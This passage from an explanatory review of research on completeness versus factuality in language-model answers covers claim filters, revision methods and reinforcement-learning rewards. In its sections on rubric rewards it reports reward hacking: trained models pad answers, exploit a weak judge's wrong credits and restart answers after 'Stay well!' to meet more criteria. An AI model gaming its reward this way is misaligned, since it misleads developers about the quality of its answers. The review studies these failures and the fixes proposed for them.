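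For the Venus answer at threshold 4, the program would also delete the claim about 460 °C and leave only "Venus has a thick atmosphere". The result would be coherent but even less complete. To limit such losses, one version of the method averages each claim's score with the median score of the claims that depend on it. The score of the claim about trapping heat would rise from 2 to 3, because the claim that follows from it has a high score.

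Similarly, the filtered answer is guaranteed to be coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if GPT-4o produces a poor graph. A poor graph may, however, cause the program to delete more than necessary.

On math problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the answers met the standard, and nearly 90% of them when 85% did. The original filter fell short of its targets under this stricter standard. The filtered answers were also more useful as drafts. GPT-4 got 28% of the problems wrong on its own, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues then asked it to complete a filtered version of its solution:

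| α | Errors after completing an ordinary filtered draft | Errors after completing a coherent draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 19% | 14% |

Coherence did not make the answers more complete. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. The others ended before reaching it.

It is unclear how well this works for ordinary long answers. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried it on biographies, but the graphs made no sense and sometimes contained cycles, because the facts of a life don't follow from one another. An answer to a "why" question is probably somewhere in between, since it contains both a chain of causes and separate facts. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long answers with many claims.

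*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extended the approach to scientific text. As the model writes, a program checks that each statement is consistent with scientific laws and follows from the statements before it. If one fails, the program keeps the verified text and has the model write a different next step, so an error doesn't have to leave a gap. In the paper's example, the model wrongly writes that the normal force does work in a solution about a block on a slope, then replaces that step.

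They report that 91.7% of their system's outputs on a set of physics problems were scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4, and that its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. Generating and checking a solution took an average of 53 seconds. This evidence is weak because the system's accuracy on math problems is 48.9% in one table and 47.9% in another, and removing parts of the system sometimes raised its accuracy. The paper also repeats much of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' text, including their account of the failed test on biographies.

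### Teaching a model to leave claims out

A filter has to split, score and rebuild every answer. A model can instead learn to write the shorter answer itself. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user request a level of factual precision, such as 90%. They made training examples from biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model:

1. The model writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into claims.
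2. The model rates each claim by the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false.
3. A program deletes the least certain claims one at a time until the share of correct claims reaches the target.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text, keeping the original wording where possible.

They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%, which gave 3,302 training examples, and tested the trained model on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often a biography reached the requested precision.

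| Requested precision | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to include only what it was confident about did not help. Training did, but the trained model still missed the target at least three times in four. Oddly, the last row shows that a user who wanted a biography at least 80% correct would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography that is 100% correct also meets the 80% target.

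Gong and colleagues also plotted average precision against the average number of facts in a biography, with one point for each requested level. At the same precision, the trained model usually included more facts than the model given only the instruction, though the difference was small except at high precision. The count includes false facts, but when precision is equal, a higher count means more true facts.

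*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Its method, calibration-aware generation, lets a model reason freely but trains it to answer cautiously. For 5,000 questions from ELI5, the researchers used VeriScore to check each sentence of a model's reasoning and labeled the sentence reliable if enough of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to use only facts from the reliable sentences. The models learned to write both the labels and the reduced answer. Smaller models were trained further to learn from a larger one.

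The results below are averages over five benchmarks, after all the training each model received:

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

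Precision rose by 8 to 10 points, while recall fell by 1 to 3 points for the Qwen models and rose for the Llama models. The researchers had to teach the Llama models to reason before answering, which may explain why their recall rose. Leaving out doubtful parts also worked far better than training a model to decline whole questions, which cut the combined F1 score of Qwen3 8B from 65.6 to 30.2.

Recall fell only slightly, even though the Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the deleted text may have contained no checkable facts. Recall is also capped at a target number of claims, as in F1@K, so an answer with more true claims than the target can lose some of them, even ones the question called for, without any drop in recall.

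The researchers called a sentence reliable if a large enough share of its claims were supported. They chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1, which was about 40% to 50%. This fits the break-even chance under F1, which can't exceed 50%. Uses in which errors do more harm would need a stricter cut-off.

### Revising instead of deleting

When a model has a source document, it can correct a false claim or add a missing fact instead of only deleting. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studied how repairing one quality of a summary affects the others. FineSurE, the checker that matches sentences with key facts, flagged missing key facts, sentences with errors and sentences without any key fact. Llama 3.1 8B then revised the summaries. The first row shows the original summaries.

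| What the model was told to repair | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Faithfulness | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Conciseness | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three at once, after ReFeed training | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Repairing conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points, a statistically reliable loss. Repairing faithfulness lowered it by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Two earlier methods that target only faithfulness lowered it more, by 2.6 and 3.6 points. A likely cause is that the model overcorrects, deleting a whole sentence to fix one wrong detail.

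Repairing completeness improved all three scores, an exception to Yun and colleagues' conclusion that working on one quality harms the others. Adding facts is much safer when the model can take them from the source than when it has to recall them from memory, as GPT-4o did for its longer biographies.

When the model repaired the three qualities one after another, the order favored the last one. Completeness reached 63.2 when it was repaired last and 55.3 when conciseness was repaired last, presumably because the model then cut some of the facts it had just added. ReFeed avoids this by training the model to consider all the feedback together, question feedback that seems wrong and go back when one repair undoes another. With ReFeed, the order of the feedback changed the scores by less than one point. Yun and colleagues generated the training examples with a larger reasoning model and kept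 only those in which the revised summary improved on all three scores.

Both the feedback and the final scores came from FineSurE, though with different LLMs, so the gains partly reflect FineSurE's definitions of the three qualities. A separate human evaluation showed the same overall trend.

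## What models learn when trained for completeness or for factuality

Filters and revisions repair an answer that a model has already written, while training can change what it writes in the first place. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a reward model or an LLM judge gives each answer a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, so rewarding only completeness can make its answers less accurate, and rewarding only factuality can make them less detailed.

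### Three rewards for one answer

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model scores each whole answer with a single number, which doesn't show which sentence had the problem. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full demonstration of an alternative that uses separate rewards for separate kinds of error.

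Their dataset, QA-Feedback, contains ambiguous factual questions, each with passages that hold the information needed. They first trained T5-large, a model far smaller than today's chatbots, on 1,000 answers written by people. Workers then marked the errors in its answers to other questions. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Three reward models learned from the marks:

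| Reward model | What it scores | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, repetition and coherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality, judged against the passages | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | The whole answer | A number that falls as more is missing | 70.9% of pairs |

A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, so the narrower questions were easier to learn.

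The combined reward for the token at position t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ [t = Tⱼᵏ] × wₖ × Rₖ(x, y, j) − β × log(P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ))

k stands for a reward model and j for a segment that it scores. The bracket is 1 if token t is the last in that segment and 0 otherwise. Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score for segment j of answer y to question x, and wₖ is the weight of that reward model. The last term penalizes drift from the original model to keep the writing fluent. P is the probability that the model now gives to token aₜ after the text sₜ, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty.

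The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. One sample question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence falsely says that it takes longer, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, the second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. The total is 0.9, but the training program also receives the −0.5 at the end of the false sentence.

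People compared answers to 200 test questions from a model trained this way and one trained with ordinary RLHF. They judged the first model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors. On overall quality, people preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the RLHF model's in 24.5%, a small difference, although only the RLHF model had trained on overall preferences.

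### What happens when the weights change

Wu and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight for relevance. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of segments that the reward models judged free of error. The completeness score has no fixed scale.

| Weight for relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
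| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Factuality and completeness both rose as relevance fell. The model could copy from the passages, so longer answers were more complete and better supported. In contrast, GPT-4o's precision fell when it wrote longer biographies from memory, without passages to copy from.

The change in length follows from how the reward is calculated. If the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence with one comma, it gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. The net effect is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so such padding raises the reward only at the lowest weight.

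Removing one reward at a time had larger effects. These results come from a different set of questions:

| Reward removed | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, made little use of the passages and invented details. Its factuality score was lower than before reinforcement learning (73.5%).

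The scores in both tables come from the reward models that guided the training, so they may overstate how well it worked. The researchers also read 30 examples by hand, and 24 of them followed the pattern in the first table.

### Rubrics that mostly reward coverage

Many developers now use rubrics as rewards, because an LLM judge can check an answer against a list of criteria even when the question has no single right answer. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what models learn from this reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure.

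They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by LLMs. An LLM judge checked the criteria during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then rated the medical answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
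| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require something to be absent, such as false or invented statements, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but can hardly list every way it might go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

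Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, with more claims and more false ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The extra errors apparently came from making more claims, and the study can't be used to prove that the rubrics caused them.

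The panel had instructions to give 5 points for one or two false claims and 3 for three or four, whatever the length of the answer, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would score lower. This rule is reasonable if each false claim does harm, but the fall in factual correctness scores doesn't show that the model became less accurate per claim.

In HealthBench, whose rubrics include penalties, presence criteria carry a smaller share of the weight (76.1%). On HealthBench questions, the same model's completeness again rose (by 0.84) and its factual correctness fell (by 0.42), but its overall quality fell by only 0.24.

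When the judge is weak, the model also learns which criteria the judge credits wrongly. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15% to 21% throughout. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The ratings in the table come from training with the stronger judge, so a better judge did not solve the problem of one-sided rubrics.

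### Adding precision to the reward

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat the ordinary rubric reward as a measure of recall and add a measure of precision. They call the result FORK. An LLM splits the answer into units of about one sentence, and a unit counts only if it is both necessary and correct.

Necessity depends on how much each unit contributes to the rubric. Every criterion has one credit, which the units that help to meet it share equally:

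cᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼᵢ / Kⱼ

Here mⱼᵢ is 1 if unit i helps meet criterion j and 0 otherwise, and Kⱼ is the number of units that help meet it. An LLM judge sets a threshold for each answer, and a unit is necessary if its credit cᵢ reaches the threshold. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the F-beta score of precision and rubric recall.

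Suppose a rubric on why Venus is hot has two equally important criteria, that its atmosphere is thick and that the atmosphere traps heat. A made-up answer has four sentences:

| Sentence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Venus has a thick atmosphere. | 0.5 |
| That atmosphere traps heat. | 1 |
| The air there is extremely dense. | 0.5 |
| The planet has the name of a Roman goddess. | 0 |

If the threshold is 0.75, only the second sentence counts as necessary, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40. Deleting the third sentence gives the first one full credit, which raises precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.80. The method marks both copies of a repeated point as unnecessary, which penalizes the first copy too much, but the model still scores higher by removing only one of them.

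Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model's answers with the original model's, without the rubrics. These are the results on medical questions:

| Reward | Recall on RubricHub-Medical | Precision on RubricHub-Medical | Length in characters | Wins on RubricHub-Medical | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
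| Standard rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference of an LLM judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

OnlineRubrics is an earlier method that adds new criteria during training. Its answers won 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub-Medical and 22.1% on HealthBench, while FORK's won 68.0% and 74.1%. The paper's abstract attributes OnlineRubrics' win rates to the original coverage reward, but the standard reward did even worse.

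The standard reward produced some odd answers. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model ended its reply with "Stay well!" and then started answering again, several times. Each new answer gave it another chance to meet a criterion, and the reward did not penalize repetition.

FORK's main advantage over the plain preference reward was its higher recall, since their win rates were close. FORK raised completeness from 4.83 to 5.73 without the usual loss of accuracy. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness 4.81 for FORK, 4.90 for the original model and 3.77 for standard coverage.

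Results depended on how the reward included precision. A model trained with two general criteria added to the rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, won only 4.3% of comparisons on RubricHub-Medical, because two more criteria have little weight in a long rubric. Averaging precision and recall instead of using F1 lowered recall to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content. With an F-score using β = 1.25, which gives recall slightly more weight than precision, FORK matched the standard reward's recall with answers less than half as long.

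GPT-5.4 used the panel instructions from the reward hacking study, which favor short, accurate answers over long ones with several errors. FORK also won 84.8% of comparisons on RubricHub-Medical and 88.6% on HealthBench under a different set of instructions.

### Answers that are safe and thin

The opposite failure occurs when the reward penalizes unsupported statements but not omissions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared five rewards on two small models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The rewards combine four scores:

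- **G (grounding)** is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported and 0 otherwise. The support can come from a supplied document or, if there is none, from general knowledge.
- **C (coverage)** is 0.8 times the share of required rubric points that the answer covers. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer covers every required point.
- **F** is the number of supported sentences.
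- **R (relevance)** is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one by the original model and 0 otherwise.

The table shows averages over four tests of long answers. Grounding is the share of answers without an unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | Llama: grounding | Llama: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% |
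| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 49.6% | 22.3% |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 R | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 R | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% |
| C | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% |

The Llama model's figures in the second and third rows of the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, so the figures here come from the paper's separate results for each test.

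Rewarding grounding alone roughly doubled grounding and reduced coverage. This reward favors short answers because, if each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer has a 77% chance of earning the reward and a twenty-sentence answer has a 36% chance. In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for very short answers, so the table shows the effect with that penalty in place. The paper's title mentions refusal, but the effect measured was less complete answers.

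The effect was clearest when the model had a document to work from. On those questions, Qwen's share of fully grounded answers rose from 44% to 81%, while coverage fell from 60% to 43% and the number of claims from about 9.5 to 4.6.

However, Qwen's average exaggerates the loss of coverage. About 70% of the loss came from biographies written from memory, where coverage dropped from 39% to about 4%. Coverage there dropped about as far under every other reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the grounding reward can't be the cause. On the other three tests together, coverage fell only from 48% to 43%.

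Rewarding both supported sentences and general preference (third row) did not restore the missing content. Neither score measures whether an answer includes the facts the question calls for. Rewarding coverage alone produced the most complete answers but the fewest fully grounded ones.

The researchers prefer the fifth reward because training with it improved on the original model in grounding, coverage and two tasks unlike the training questions. In creative writing, for example, Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent was 29.2%, compared with 20.8% before training and 10.8% after training for grounding alone. But for the Llama model, the simpler fourth reward kept all the grounding achieved by the grounding-only reward and doubled the coverage.

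Because G is all or nothing, the mixed rewards penalize only the first unsupported sentence in an answer. Suppose a rubric has ten required points. Under the fourth reward, covering one more point adds 0.04, and the first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5. In an answer with no errors so far, adding a doubtful point is worthwhile only if it is at least 92% likely to be supported. Once the answer contains one unsupported sentence, the reward encourages the model to add as many points as it can.

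### Rewarding recall and precision from memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, applied both kinds of reward to answers written from memory, the case in which fuller answers are most likely to contain errors. Their method, KLCF, first finds out what the model can already state correctly:

1. The original model answers each question eight times.
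2. A small model splits the answers into claims, and another model checks the claims against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for the question.
4. The supported and refuted claims serve as examples for a small truthfulness model, which learns to estimate whether a claim is true without searching.

During training, the reward for an answer has three main parts:

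recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = average truthfulness score of the answer's claims

The first two terms count how many checklist facts the answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out. The third also covers claims that are not on the checklist. The best weights for these three terms, in that order, were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format and penalize excessive length.

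These results are for Qwen2.5-14B. The FActScore column gives precision on biographies. LongWiki contains questions based on Wikipedia articles, and recall there follows the F1@K method, with K = 32.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Wins against the original model on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist recall and precision | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
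| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| All three | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone made the model much more accurate but nearly halved its recall on LongWiki. On LongFact, recall stayed close to the original model's, so the loss of recall depends on the questions. Training with all three rewards raised precision by about 12 points on LongWiki and raised recall slightly.

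A model can improve on both completeness and factuality because it doesn't normally state everything it knows. If it gave a fact correctly in one of eight attempts, training can make it state that fact more reliably. KLCF's main limit is that its checklist can't include a fact the original model never stated, so the reward doesn't penalize leaving that fact out, however important it is to the question. Li and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff for teaching the model to express its own knowledge honestly rather than to learn new facts.

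### The same trade-offs in summaries

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, had already found similar effects in summaries. Thirteen models summarized 14,000 documents, and Llama 3 70B scored the summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness by checking individual sentences and key facts. The researchers then paired better and worse summaries of the same document and trained Llama 3 8B on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better text in each pair more likely without a separate reward model.

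| What made a summary "better" | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training for completeness slightly lowered faithfulness, and training for conciseness cut completeness by 9 points. Training for faithfulness barely affected completeness, unlike training with the grounding reward for long answers. This is probably partly because faithfulness here is the share of sentences without errors, so an error in one sentence doesn't remove credit for the others. Training for the average of the three scores improved all of them.

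Human judges confirmed the result on a sample of the summaries. In their ratings, training on the average raised the model's faithfulness from 90.2% to 98.0% and its completeness from 63.6% to 69.7%. Both final scores were higher than those of the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The level of detail in the feedback mattered. When the same 70B judge gave each summary a single overall score from 1 to 5, training on those scores raised completeness only to 59.5% and conciseness to 51.4%. The overall scores nearly always favored summaries by LLMs over those by older programs, so they gave the model little information about what makes one good summary better than another.

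### What the remedies share and what they cost

All these methods reward completeness and accuracy together, but they define and combine the two differently:

| Study | What a complete answer contains | How the method checks accuracy | How it combines the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | What workers found missing, given the passages | A reward model compares sentences with the passages | Weighted sum |
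| Ryu and colleagues | Criteria in a rubric | An LLM judge assesses each sentence | F-beta |
| Wang and colleagues | Required and optional points in a rubric | An LLM judge uses a document or general knowledge | Weighted sum |
| Li and colleagues | Correct facts that the original model can state | A small model scores each claim | Weighted sum |
| Song and colleagues | Key facts | An LLM judge compares sentences with the source | Average, used to choose pairs |

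Combined rewards usually scored lower than a one-sided reward on the quality that reward targeted, by an amount that depends on how the combined rewards are weighted. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, FORK had lower recall than standard coverage (58.9% compared with 64.4%) but a higher win rate (67.1% compared with 16.1%). KLCF's FActScore was 8 points lower with the combined reward than with the truthfulness reward alone.

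The methods also differ in how much computing they need. For every answer, FORK needs an LLM to split the text, match sentences to criteria, set a threshold and check facts, and training used 16 answers per question. KLCF took about 20 hours to prepare, after which scoring an answer took 2 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for a FActScore reward that searches for evidence. Developers can reuse KLCF's checklists in later training runs.

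Only two of the studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, had people judge the trained models' answers. The others used LLM judges for both training and testing. Ryu and colleagues tested with a stronger judge than they trained with, which reduces the risk that the trained model only learned to score well with one judge. Their training judge agreed only moderately with three leading models about which sentences were necessary (a correlation of 0.53), and better about which were correct (0.70). Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of LLM judges with medical and science experts on older models' answers, and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. They trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

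Most of the trained models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and T5-large is smaller. Larger models know more, so they may be able to give fuller answers with fewer guesses. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the effect did not shrink. Li and colleagues tested KLCF on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. LongWiki recall rose by 10, 2 and 15 points respectively, and precision rose by 13, 12 and 8 points. The gains in recall show no steady trend with size, and none of these studies trained a model as large as the leading commercial ones.
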